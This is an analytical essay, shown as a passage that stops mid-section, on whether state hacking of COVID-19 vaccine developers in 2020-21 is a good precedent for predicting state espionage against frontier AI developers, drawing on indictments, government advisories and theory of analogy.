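# Limits of the Pandemic Vaccine Analogy for Predicting State Targeting of AI Developers

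## The vaccine comparison and what it is used to predict

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several governments accused other states of hacking the companies, universities and agencies that were working on vaccines. Officials and security researchers now expect states to hack the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and some think this has already happened. The vaccine episode seems like a natural precedent because it is recent, much of it is public, and some of the same states are named in both cases. Its value as a precedent depends on what one wants to predict and on which differences between a vaccine and an AI model matter to a spy.

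### The two cases

Vaccine research began within weeks of the outbreak, and attempts to steal it soon followed. In May 2020 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, warned that hackers backed by China were targeting American research on vaccines and treatments, according to The Hill's *Top DHS official says to expect ‘every intelligence service’ to target COVID-19*. Roddel's (2020) *Expert points out striking details in Russian cyber spies’ attacks* summarised a July warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about Russian attacks on vaccine developers in three countries. Microsoft reported the same year that one Russian and two North Korean groups had attacked seven companies. Governments had a clear motive, since a working vaccine would let them protect their citizens and reopen their economies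 before their rivals did.

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that their proprietary models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A state that copied one would therefore save a great deal. Here too, accusations are already public. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models through "industrial-scale campaigns". The alleged method was distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities.

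The main things to steal from an AI developer are its model weights and its algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. A 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, focused on protecting weights because they condense many expensive inputs (computing power, prepared data, better algorithms) into one object, and because in some cases a thief could use the whole model for a tiny fraction of the training cost. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes this reasoning. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and design knowledge for building better models, held in code, documents and people's heads. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thought their theft was the more urgent worry, because stolen weights would give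 China one model that would soon be old, whereas stolen methods would help it build the next ones.

"Targeting" here means a state's attempt to obtain an organisation's secrets, whether or not it succeeds. A phishing email that nobody opens and a bribe that an employee turns down both count.

### The inference in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning from vaccines to AI goes like this:

1. In 2020 and 2021 states hacked, or tried to hack, the developers of COVID-19 vaccines.
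2. They did so because the research was valuable to them.
3. The models and methods of frontier AI developers are valuable to states as well.
4. So states will hack, or try to hack, frontier AI developers.

Even if everything before the conclusion is accepted, it still depends on the assumption that the research's value was enough to attract hackers, regardless of the political conditions in 2020. *Why spies are targeting vaccine research*, an article by Brett Winterford from the middle of that year, lists some of those conditions: a trade war between the United States and China, Chinese claims over shipping lanes, and an American president who was threatening to defund the World Health Organization. Washington was also paying for research on condition that Americans got the results first, which in Winterford's view invited countries that normally respect intellectual property to stop doing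 so. If conditions like these contributed to the hacking, equally valuable research in calmer times might attract fewer hackers.

Jeffrey Ladish, then on Anthropic's security staff, and the governance researcher Lennart Heim also argued in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022) that what matters is how valuable states believe AI to be. A state may pursue a capability that turns out to be useless, or ignore one that would have changed its fortunes. Health ministers in 2020 didn't need to be persuaded that a vaccine mattered, but persuading states that AI mattered took longer. In 2024, Aschenbrenner still thought that the Chinese leadership had not fully grasped the stakes and so was holding back its most extreme methods.

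### Who has drawn the comparison

The best-known comparison between the vaccine race and the AI race comes from Chris Krebs, then the director of CISA. In an interview with Winterford, he said of the vaccine race, "I have likened this to the race to Quantum and the race to AI". He reasoned that whoever got a vaccine first could have a large advantage both in the market and at home, so every foreign intelligence service was trying to find out who was doing what.

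Krebs was explaining vaccine espionage by pointing to technology races his audience already knew about. He was not forecasting attacks on AI companies. The vaccine hacks were still under way, so he could not have treated them as a finished precedent.

Few writers have since argued in print from vaccines to AI. Those who warn of AI theft mostly cite other precedents. Ladish and Heim cite the theft of American drone designs. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, starts from a Chinese intelligence officer's pursuit of jet-engine secrets. The *Foreign Affairs* article *America’s Endangered AI* (2026) uses the telecoms company Nortel and the wind-turbine supplier American Superconductor, and The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* uses Huawei. The US National Security Commission on Artificial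 Intelligence reported in 2021, when the vaccine accusations were recent, but *Technology Protection*, the summary of its chapter on theft, doesn't mention them. Perhaps the closest is a March 2024 item from the security newsletter OODA Loop, which relays a prediction that AI developers could become bigger targets than chip makers and biotechnology companies but doesn't argue from the pandemic.

So the four steps above reconstruct an argument that people find natural but have rarely, if ever, defended at length. Arguments of this form are common, though. Mahmood infers from the jet-engine case and the high value of AI secrets that similar campaigns are "no doubt underway" against AI companies. The reasoning would be the same with vaccines in place of jet engines.

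### Five predictions in one

The claim that states will hack AI developers combines several forecasts, and the vaccine record could be a good guide to some of them but not others.

The prediction that needs the least evidence is that states target AI developers at all. To support it, the vaccine record only has to show that states will target civilian research when they want it badly, including research at companies with no defence business. One clear case is nearly enough to show this.

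It is harder to predict which states will target AI developers. Every country had people to vaccinate and therefore some use for the vaccine data, and in June 2020 Krebs told a podcast that he expected "every intelligence service" to be involved. The motives for stealing AI vary more. China is competing to build the technology, but North Korea is not. The security company Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* argues that North Korea has no race to win and that a productivity gain of 20 to 30 per cent in its existing hacking would be enough, given that its hackers took $2.8 billion from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025. A state like that may be content with access to a good model, by whatever route, and have little use for the research behind it.

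The reported methods also differ. Public warnings about vaccine developers mostly concerned remote intrusion, such as emails that led Gilead executives to fake login pages. For AI, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) stresses recruited insiders and operatives who get hired for remote jobs under false identities. Distillation adds a route with no real counterpart in 2020, when vaccine developers had no product that a rival could query over the internet. But this contrast may partly reflect who did the reporting. Cybersecurity agencies find hackers because they look for hackers, and one pharmaceutical executive told Winterford that rivals pieced their knowledge together from hacked databases and from "somebody they're paying off".

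A forecast of duration predicts whether states' targeting of AI developers will fade. AI development has no obvious end, unlike the race for a first vaccine, so the targeting may last longer. But each model becomes outdated, which could reduce the incentive to steal it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Luisa Rodriguez asked Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weights, whether the next generation of models limits the value of stolen weights, and his answer began with "it depends".

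The vaccine record is least useful for predicting whether states will succeed in stealing from AI developers, because observers disagreed about how much was stolen from vaccine makers. A private-sector executive with wide access to threat data described the theft to Winterford as rampant. In Fortune's *covid 19 vaccine distribution effort targeted by hackers* (2020), Marene Allison, the security chief of Johnson & Johnson, said that everyone in her position was seeing attempts by states, but cautioned that reports of North Korean hackers targeting her company did not mean that they had got in. The success of attacks on AI developers is also uncertain. *America's Endangered AI* tells policymakers to expect adversaries to probe AI systems with the "same intensity and success" as other strategic industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing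 model weights as of December 2025, although an undetected theft would not appear in the public record. Mahmood reports a belief among insiders that states steal them regularly.

### Choosing the cases to learn from

A forecast about states targeting AI developers could start from jet engines or the atomic bomb instead of vaccines. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such starting points the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one, and a new case belongs to many such sets. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a fifty-year-old woman will live to eighty. The records for all women give one figure, those for women who smoke another, and those for women in her town a third. She belongs to all three groups, and the insurer cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which figure to use.

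Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* argues that versions of the reference class problem affect every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek proposes treating conditional probability as fundamental. On this view, a person has one probability of reaching eighty given that she is a woman and another given that she is a woman who smokes, but no probability independent of such conditions. Hájek concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which probability an insurer should act on.

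Predictions about AI developers depend heavily on the choice of reference class. Aschenbrenner compares them to the wartime atomic project and expects a rival state to spend billions on infiltrating them. A forecaster who groups them with Nortel and the jet-engine makers would expect years of commercial theft for the benefit of particular firms. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the early Cold War may be the closest historical match. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence declined to choose, writing in its *Final Report* that "no comfortable historical reference" captures AI's effect on national security.

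The vaccine class has its own weakness, which is that its many intrusions all come from one pandemic. The same emergency prompted all the attacks at about the same time, so the hacked companies were not independent trials of how states behave. Adding more victims to the list gives little further evidence that a different technology would provoke another campaign, although it does make it more certain that this one took place.

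### Likenesses, differences and unknowns

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse offered a way to work with a single comparison when there is no set of cases to count. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), she divided an analogy into three parts, using the old picture of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. Likenesses, such as the fact that balls and molecules both move and collide, make up the positive analogy. Differences, such as the balls having colours that molecules lack, make up the negative analogy. Properties that nobody has yet checked make up the neutral analogy. Predictions come from this third part, because a physicist can ask whether something true of the balls is also true of the gas.

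Hesse also wanted the similarities to be relevant to causes. Ten shared features don't support a prediction if none of them produced the result being predicted. Likewise, a difference is relevant only if it changes what the first case lets us expect of the second. The fact that vaccines are biological and models are digital is therefore relevant only if it affects what a thief can do with the stolen material. American regulators approve a drug's whole manufacturing process along with its contents, down to the type of filter, so a thief who wanted to make an approved copy would need far more than a formula. AI secrets seem quicker to use. Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reported that spies can exploit them faster than secrets taken from chip makers.

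Vaccines and AI are alike in that private organisations hold costly research, several states want it, and being first brings an advantage. When Krebs made his remark, it was unknown, at least for AI, how long a stolen secret would stay useful.

### The argument that states have more reason to steal AI

The most promising defence of the comparison starts from the biggest difference between the two cases, which is how long the secrets last. Much vaccine research was going to become public anyway, because developers publish trial results and a patent application stays secret for no more than about eighteen months. States still targeted the research, at the risk of exposure and of condemnation for something that Australia's cyber ambassador called "out of bounds". AI companies increasingly keep their methods to themselves (Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading ones had stopped publishing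 their advances) and have no plans to release the weights of their best models. If a state will take risks to get research that will soon be public, it has more reason to take them for research that won't be. On this view, states should be expected to target AI developers at least as heavily as they targeted vaccine developers.

It's a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the two cases being very alike. But it relies on some assumptions that one could reject.

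One assumption is that the thieves wanted what was about to be published. The drug companies that Winterford interviewed thought instead that states were after process know-how, the practical knowledge of how to manufacture a product reliably, which companies often leave out of patents and papers. If they were right, the vaccine secrets were more like AI secrets than the defence supposes. That would remove the grounds for saying that states have more reason to steal AI secrets than vaccine secrets, but it would also strengthen the ordinary comparison between the two.

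Another assumption is that a secret is worth more the longer it lasts. In a pandemic, though, even a few weeks' advance knowledge could be worth a great deal. A security executive guessed, in comments to Winterford, that states "just want to know if any of it works", and that answer loses its value once the trial results are out. Information that urgent could be worth more than a secret that lasts for years.

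The shakiest assumption seems to be that a secret keeps its value as long as it is unpublished. A rival may find the same method independently, or a better model may make the stolen one obsolete. Even if the defence succeeds completely, it is only about how much states want AI secrets. It doesn't show how they would try to get them, and it shows little about whether they would succeed, since a company that means to keep something secret for years may also guard it better.

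Evidence that has emerged since 2020 can test the defence, because it bears on how quickly the vaccine secrets stopped being secret and how long an AI developer's lead lasts when nothing is stolen.

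## What indictments and official warnings show about vaccine hacking

Most of what outsiders know about vaccine hacking comes from two American indictments, a handful of government warnings and a few company reports. An agency may warn only that some group was after vaccine research, whereas prosecutors give dates, methods and, in one case, the instructions an intelligence officer sent to a hacker. These sources are good evidence that several states tried to get the research, but much weaker evidence of what they got.

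### From the first probes to the vaccine rollout

The earliest dated attempts appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, former classmates at a college in Chengdu. Prosecutors said that on 25 and 27 January 2020 Li searched for weaknesses at a Maryland biotech company, which had announced less than a week earlier that it was researching a possible COVID-19 vaccine. On 27 January he also scouted the network of a Massachusetts company known to be working on one. On 1 February he turned to a California company that had announced antiviral research the day before, and in May to another that was helping to develop test kits.

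Prosecutors named none of these companies. Williams noted in *DOJ Charges Chinese Hackers for Trying to Steal COVID-19 Research* that Moderna is based in Massachusetts and that Gilead, in California, had announced its work on the antiviral remdesivir on 31 January. These dates and places fit the indictment, but neither company responded to requests for comment.

Prosecutors did not allege that Li got into any of the four networks or that COVID-19 data left them. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release, *Two Chinese Hackers Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*, uses the phrase "probed for vulnerabilities", and Fortune (2020) reported that it was unclear whether the hackers had got any further. Kissick (2020), in *Justice Department Charges Two Chinese Nationals with COVID-Related Hacking*, wrongly described the charges as covering "the theft of terabytes of COVID-19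 research data". The terabytes prosecutors alleged were everything the pair had stolen since 2009, including drawings of gas turbines and the source code of an unreleased video game. The mistake hardly matters for forecasting whether states will try to steal something, but counting these four attempts as thefts would badly skew a forecast of whether they will succeed.

It is also uncertain whether a state was behind the probes. According to prosecutors, Li and Dong worked with an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service, but also stole for their own profit, and Li once tried to extort $15,000 in cryptocurrency from a software company. Prosecutors never say that the officer ordered the COVID-19 probes, and Li may have been looking for something he could sell.

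The case against another Chinese hacker, Xu Zewei, leaves less room for that doubt. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Arrest of Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker*, from July 2025, describes him as an employee of a private company, Shanghai Powerock Network, who took orders from the ministry's Shanghai bureau. On 19 February 2020, he allegedly told an officer there that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. Three days later, the officer allegedly told him to target the email accounts of particular virologists and immunologists working on COVID-19, and Xu later confirmed that he had the contents of their mailboxes. If the allegations are true, a state asked for pandemic research and a hacker delivered at least some of it, though from a university's email rather than from a vaccine manufacturer.

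Xu denies the charges. Italian police arrested him in July 2025 while he was on holiday in Milan, and he says they have the wrong man, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*. Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026. Two days later he pleaded not guilty in Houston, according to Cluley (2026), in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*. China's foreign ministry opposed the extradition and said that cases against Chinese citizens were being fabricated. Xu faces up to 77 years in prison if convicted on all counts. His co-defendant, Zhang Yu, is still free. In October the State Department offered $10 million for information on Zhang's whereabouts, according to Greig (2026), in *US posts $10 million reward for accused Chinese ‘Hafnium’ hacker*. No jury had ruled on the evidence against either man by then.

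Attempts by other states came to light in the spring. Winterford recounts that the fake login pages meant for Gilead's executives arrived in April 2020, shortly before the company announced the results of its final-stage remdesivir trials. Reuters linked them to Iran, whose mission to the United Nations denied any involvement. In mid-April a foreign hacker broke into a Canadian biopharmaceutical company, almost certainly to steal its intellectual property, according to the Canadian government. The FBI and CISA issued their warning about China in May. Beijing rejected such accusations as slander and said China was leading the world in vaccine research.

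The warning about Russia followed on 16 July. In NCSC's *Advisory* (2020), British and Canadian agencies assessed that the hacking group APT29, also called Cozy Bear, was "almost certainly" part of the Russian intelligence services, and the US National Security Agency agreed. They thought it "highly likely" that the group wanted information on how companies were developing and testing vaccines. The agencies were therefore less sure of the group's aim than of its identity. They didn't name the victims. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Russia had nothing to do with the attacks.

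In November, Microsoft reported that Russian and North Korean groups had targeted companies in Canada, France, India, South Korea and the United States. Microsoft said its products had blocked most of the attempts. One of the two North Korean groups had posed as recruiters and the other as the World Health Organization.

In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which approves drugs for the EU, disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. Pfizer and BioNTech said the intruders had seen documents from their vaccine application. Some of the material appeared online in January 2021, and the agency said the hackers had altered part of it in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later blamed Russian and Chinese hackers, though the agency named no state.

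In February 2021, after a briefing by South Korea's intelligence service, a South Korean lawmaker said that North Korea had tried to hack Pfizer. In March, the security company Cyfirma told Reuters that a Chinese group had looked for weaknesses at two Indian vaccine makers, the Serum Institute and Bharat Biotech.

### Why states with so little in common took part

In 2020, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all wanted the same secret, which is rare, because each had a population to protect and none could know which vaccine would work. Even a state with no hope of making a modern vaccine could use early trial results to decide which doses to order.

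By February 2020, the Chinese company BrightGene had announced that it had copied remdesivir and was about to mass-produce it, while trials were still testing whether the drug helped COVID-19 patients. According to Winterford, BrightGene reasoned that if the drug worked, a Chinese company would already have a head start on saving lives. The case shows how valuable a lead of a few months could seem. The authorities later censured BrightGene for claiming that the state supported the project. Nobody has shown that the company used stolen data.

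There were also less benign reasons for vaccine hacking. A state that learned which specialised filter a foreign manufacturer depended on could try to buy up the supply and delay a competing vaccine. Whoever altered and leaked the European Medicines Agency's documents seems to have wanted to discredit a vaccine, which does not require the ability to make one.

A shared emergency therefore explains the breadth of the targeting well, but it explains China's part less well. Li and Dong allegedly stole two gigabytes of data from a Massachusetts drug company in early 2019, including the chemical structure of drugs against infections and the processes for making them, and 105 gigabytes from a California company that was developing a treatment for a common chronic disease. Between 2011 and 2018, four other Chinese nationals allegedly ran a hacking campaign that stole research on infectious diseases,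 among other things, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*. If prosecutors are right, hackers tied to the MSS were stealing medical research when there was no urgent demand for it, so China would probably have been a suspect even without the pandemic. The vaccine cases offer no similar history for Russia, Iran or North Korea.

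This difference matters for AI because a frontier model does not meet a need that every government has at the same time. Countries without a vaccine in 2021 suffered deaths and business closures that year as a result. The harm from going a year without the best AI model is much harder to estimate and depends on the country. For its existing hacking, North Korea might only need a subscription under a false name or an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. Russia and Iran might want AI for their armed forces, hacking or propaganda, but they too could decide that last year's model is good enough. None of them faces a deadline after which a stolen model would be useless, so they can also wait for an easier target.

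Predictions based on the vaccine record probably overestimate how many states will target AI developers and how close together in time they will do it. The lack of a shared emergency matters less for China, which has its own reasons to compete in AI and a longer alleged history of stealing technology in ordinary times.

AI might yet produce its own emergency. If several governments believed a rival was months away from a decisive advantage, they would have a motive similar to that of 2020, perhaps a stronger one. But they would all have to reach that belief at about the same time. It would also have to be about AI in general or one developer's system in particular, since a state afraid of a rival's lead has little reason to steal from a company that is behind. Governments may disagree for years about how close a decisive AI system is, whereas in early 2020 the danger was the same everywhere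 and death counts were on the news every evening.

### Whether the targeting faded

The Xu case seems at first to suggest that the hacking of vaccine research ended with the vaccine race. Within a year of the order for the virologists' mailboxes, Xu and his co-conspirators were apparently reading lawyers' email for news of American policy. Prosecutors say that from late 2020 they exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange Server, a program that many organisations use to run their email. This was part of the Hafnium campaign, which the FBI says targeted more than 60,000 American organisations and got into over 12,700 of them. One victim was an international law firm, whose mailboxes the hackers allegedly searched for phrases such as "Chinese sources" and "HongKong".

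But the hackers may have kept the same aim when they began exploiting flaws in Exchange email servers. When the Justice Department announced Xu's arrest, Brett Leatherman of the FBI said that the hackers had used the later flaws "to steal additional research". Cluley lists infectious disease researchers among Hafnium's victims, and in January 2021 Xu allegedly reported breaking into a second Texas university. The same Exchange flaw would have given access to emails about policy discussions and laboratory results alike. Xu's team may have lost interest in COVID-19 by then, or it may have found a faster way to collect all kinds of information, including COVID-19 research.

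The dates in the indictments do not show when vaccine targeting fell. The last COVID-related probe on Li's list is from 12 May 2020 and the last act of any kind is from 13 June, but prosecutors filed the indictment on 7 July, so it could not have covered later activity. The charges against Xu run to June 2021, but they also cover the Exchange hacking and do not separate the theft of medical research from the rest. The accusations about Pfizer and the Indian manufacturers came after the first Western vaccines were approved, which suggests that at least some interest outlasted the race to produce the first vaccine. India's vaccine makers were by then important suppliers to other countries, so a spy might have been more interested in their production and exports than in their science.

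Public accusations of vaccine hacking seem to become scarce after the spring of 2021. States may well have lost interest once they could buy doses. Investigators may also have had less time for vaccine cases because they had thousands of hacked Exchange servers to clean up, or newspapers may have stopped asking. It is reasonable to guess that vaccine hacking was short-lived, but there is little evidence for it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a monthly count of attempts, gathered the same way throughout, and neither the indictments nor the advisories provide one.

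There is much better evidence that the hackers themselves kept pursuing other targets alongside COVID-19 research. Li and Dong had allegedly been breaking into companies since 2009. In the months when Li was looking at vaccine companies, the pair allegedly also broke into an Australian solar energy company, a Spanish defence company (from which they took about 900 gigabytes) and a British company working on artificial intelligence and cancer research. U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors allege that on 13 June 2020 alone, Li scouted an American defence contractor, a cancer biotech company, a spaceflight company, a Hong Kong email provider and a messaging app popular with Hong Kong protesters.

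Prosecutors say that the pair picked victims partly by reading business news, which helps explain how Li could target a company a day after its announcement. They usually got in through publicly known flaws in common web software, sometimes ones so recent that many users had yet to install the fix. They then installed a small program, called a web shell, that let them run commands on the victim's server from China. None of these methods was specific to medicine, so the pair could use them against a vaccine company in January and a defence contractor in March without learning anything new.

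A state with a standing hacking programme doesn't need to set up a new campaign against AI companies. It can add them to its existing targets and keep them there, since each new model gives it another reason to look. When vaccines stopped being a priority, the hackers could move to other targets, and AI is an obvious candidate. A forecast that treats vaccine hacking as a burst that died away, and expects the same with AI, will therefore predict too little hacking of AI developers.

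The vaccine comparison is weaker if hackers were already targeting drug companies in 2019, because some of the probing in 2020 would then have happened without a pandemic. Only the extra attempts show how states respond when research becomes more valuable, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many there were. The order for the virologists' mailboxes clearly counts as extra, because it was about COVID-19, and the timing of Li's activity suggests that it does too. But a raw list of vaccine-era intrusions surely overstates how much hacking the value of the vaccines caused.

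The use of contractors may also carry over from vaccine hacking to AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* describes a network of private Chinese companies that break into whatever they can, sell what the government wants and offer the rest to others. Hackers who work this way don't need to share their government's view of AI, or have one of their own, as long as they think someone will pay for what they steal. An AI developer might therefore face opportunists well before a serious state effort, and its security staff might struggle to tell the two apart.

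### What gets into the public record

An intrusion leads to a public accusation only if someone notices it, investigators connect it to a person or a state, and a government or company decides that saying so is worthwhile. Security specialists call this last step, publicly naming the state or group responsible, attribution. Intrusions drop out at each stage, and those that remain are not a random sample.

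Investigators first found Li and Dong's hacking on computers at the Hanford Site, a former nuclear production complex in Washington state. If Li had stayed away from government nuclear sites, the public might never have heard about his interest in biotech companies. Even after the pair were identified, prosecutors described only 25 victims and said that these were "only a small percentage" of hundreds.

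Which states appear in the record depends partly on who investigates and which states they focus on. The charges against Li and Dong came out of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in 2018 to prioritise Chinese national security threats. Anchorage Daily News' *U.S. accuses China of sponsoring criminal hackers targeting coronavirus vaccine research* (2020) reported that about 80 per cent of federal economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. China may be behind most such theft, but a department that prioritises Chinese cases will also find more of them, and it is hard to say how much of the 80 per cent is due to each. The timing of the announcement was also convenient, as the US secretary of state was in London to discuss tensions with China. Each state's share of cases is therefore a poor measure of its share of the hacking,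 though none of this makes the charges false.

Krebs expected every foreign intelligence service to join in, but the public accusations in this record are against only four states, all adversaries of the governments that made most of the accusations. Either he was wrong or the record omits most of the participants. Western governments had little reason to accuse one another, and even less to announce any spying of their own on Chinese or Russian vaccines. The same governments will make most of the accusations if states hack American AI developers. A similar list of culprits would be weak evidence that the two cases are alike, because it could reflect whom those governments tend to accuse.

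The delays between hacks and public charges are just as much of a problem for forecasters. Li was indicted less than six months after he first probed a vaccine company, in what Axios' *U.S. charges Chinese hackers for targeting COVID-19 research* (2020) described as probably the first American case against foreign hackers over coronavirus research. Xu's case took far longer. The break-in at the Texas university allegedly happened in February 2020, prosecutors sought a warrant for his arrest in November 2023, and they unsealed the charges in July 2025. A history of vaccine espionage written in 2022 would have missed the best-documented order from an intelligence officer. Nextgov's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state-backed hacker to US* also points out that arrests and extraditions of state hackers remain uncommon, so few of these allegations are ever contested in court.

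The absence of a comparable indictment over a frontier AI developer provides little reassurance. If a hacker copied an AI researcher's mailbox in 2025 and the case moved at the speed of Xu's, the public would learn of it around 2030. The same delay could also let a mistaken belief that such thefts are common go uncorrected, because a long period without indictments is consistent with thefts happening or not happening.

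The vaccine record contains even less about what was stolen. Prosecutors say that Xu obtained the contents of several researchers' mailboxes, but they don't describe the messages. The July advisory concerns what APT29 was trying to get. Documents from the European Medicines Agency breach are public because someone leaked them, whereas a spy who wanted a quiet advantage would have kept them secret.

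The hardest thing to establish is whether the stolen research was of any use. Prosecutors say a competitor could use the drug data that Li and Dong took in 2019 to skip expensive research, for example, but they don't claim that one did. This is even harder to establish for vaccines, because a government that only wanted to know which candidate worked would leave no trace in any product, and its decision to order one vaccine over another would look like ordinary good judgement. The government might also have gained little if the virologists whose email Xu allegedly copied in February were going to publish their findings by the summer.

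## How soon vaccine research became public

How much a spy gains by stealing a scientist's research depends partly on how soon it would have been published anyway. For most COVID-19 vaccines, outsiders can't tell how long research stayed private, because companies don't say when they finished each piece of it. This is easier to estimate for Moderna's vaccine, which the company developed with the US National Institutes of Health. Moderna published papers during development and released a trial protocol that still showed its revision dates. A South African company later tried to copy the vaccine from public information, and its staff described what they could not find.

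These dates show roughly how much of a head start a thief could have had on each item by taking it as soon as it existed. Any actual head start would probably have been shorter.

### From the genome to the vial

Every developer began with the same public information, the genome of the new coronavirus, which scientists released on 10 January 2020. An mRNA vaccine like Moderna's carries genetic instructions that the body uses to make part of a virus, in this case the spike protein on its surface, so that the immune system learns to attack it. Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) report in *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness* that they designed the vaccine's version of the spike within a day of the genome's release. They made two small changes that hold the protein in the shape it has before it fuses with a cell, a method they had worked out on the related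 MERS virus. Production for human trials began within five days of the release, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A rival with the right laboratory could have reached much the same design without stealing anything.

By the time of that first dose, the researchers had seen the vaccine provoke an immune response in several strains of mice. Corbett and colleagues published the data on 5 August, so a thief could have had them about five months early. Human results came out faster. The first trial gave 45 volunteers their first injections between 16 March and 14 April, and the interim paper, which followed them to day 57, appeared in July. The last of those measurements would date from about 9 June, so stealing them would have given a head start of roughly five weeks.

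Moderna released the protocol for its final-stage trial, *A Phase 3, Randomized, Stratified, Observer-Blind, Placebo-Controlled Study to Evaluate the Efficacy* (2020), on 17 September, according to The Hospitalist. This was three months after the first version, dated 15 June. Every page is marked "confidential". The protocol gives the dose, the plan to enrol about 30,000 people and the four lipids (fatty substances) that form a protective particle around the mRNA.

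In June, nobody could have counted on Moderna publishing its protocol. Companies normally keep protocols private until their studies are complete, according to MedCity News' *Pfizer follows Moderna’s suit in releasing Covid-19 vaccine study protocol* (2020). In Becker's Hospital Review's *Moderna details final stage COVID-19 vaccine trial protocol*, Moderna's chief medical officer, Tal Zaks, attributed this practice to competition. Moderna published its protocol after doctors and scientists had pressed vaccine makers to be more open. Since the trial was due to follow its volunteers for 25 months, a thief who assumed normal practice would have expected to have the protocol more than two years before it became public.

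A state that wanted to know whether Moderna's vaccine worked would have found little to steal from the company until November. The trial was blind, so the people assessing volunteers didn't know who had received the vaccine and who had received a placebo. A hacker might have learned how many volunteers had fallen ill, but that total wouldn't show whether the vaccine worked without the number of cases in each group. To get those numbers early, the hacker would also have needed the list of who received which injection, and a separate central system made those assignments.

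Moderna announced its first efficacy result in mid-November. The full paper, with a figure of 94.1 per cent, followed at the end of December (Federal Laboratory Consortium, *NEJM publishes findings from phase 3 NIH-Moderna vaccine trial*, 2020). Moderna's website lists its application document for emergency authorisation under 17 December. Someone with early access to the details would have gained about six weeks, and someone with early access to the headline figure perhaps a few days.

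The mRNA sequence of Moderna's vaccine stayed secret for longer than any of the results. Scientists at Stanford read it from drops left in used vials and posted it online in *Assemblies of putative SARS-CoV2-spike-encoding mRNA sequences* (Jeong, McCoy and colleagues, 2021). According to The Scientist's *Scientists Reverse Engineer mRNA Sequence of Moderna Vaccine*, the press first reported this on 29 March 2021, which was more than fourteen months after production began. The sequence of Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine was already public by then because it appeared in documents sent to the World Health Organization (WHO).

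The fourteen-month head start probably wasn't valuable, because a competent team could write its own sequence from the public genome, as other vaccine makers did. In April 2021, Jeong and colleagues also revised their post to clarify that the sequence was not a recipe for producing the vaccine.

### What patents leave out

Mary Munroe, a patent specialist, told Winterford that competitors have an "18-month blind spot" while a patent application is secret. If Moderna had applied for a patent in mid-January 2020, when production began, the application could have stayed secret until July 2021, more than six months after the efficacy paper came out.

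Most countries give the patent to whoever applies first, which makes the blind spot more important. A company that learned of a rival's invention before the rival applied could try to file first. If the rival had already applied, the company could at least stop spending money on a product it might never be free to sell. These motives are commercial, though, and a government trying to stop an epidemic might not care who held the patent.

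Some information stays secret even after a patent application is published. An American applicant has to describe the best method known at the time of filing, but companies keep improving their methods during the 18 months before publication. They can also leave out practical details. For example, Winterford says a company is unlikely to mention in a patent that a raw material works 10 per cent better when it comes from a particular supplier.

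In 2014 the Chinese company Beijing Mabworks copied an experimental Ebola treatment and said that patent documents had given it all the information it needed. When Winterford asked a pharmaceutical executive whether anyone could reproduce such drugs precisely from a patent alone, the executive replied, "That's a lie." But drug companies have an interest in saying that their products are hard to copy by honest means, so the South African work is a better test.

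### What a South African company could copy

In June 2021 the WHO announced a programme to help poorer countries make mRNA vaccines (WHO, *The mRNA vaccine technology transfer programme*). Afrigen, a small company in Cape Town, was at its centre. *‘Our project, your problem?’* (Herder and Benavides, 2024), which draws on interviews with 35 people involved, reports that the original budget relied on an established manufacturer sharing its technology. No manufacturer agreed to do so. In September the hub decided to go ahead alone, according to The Express Tribune's *In world first, South Africa's Afrigen makes mRNA Covid vaccine using Moderna*. Fortune (2022) reported that the hub chose Moderna's vaccine because so much about it was public and because Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic.

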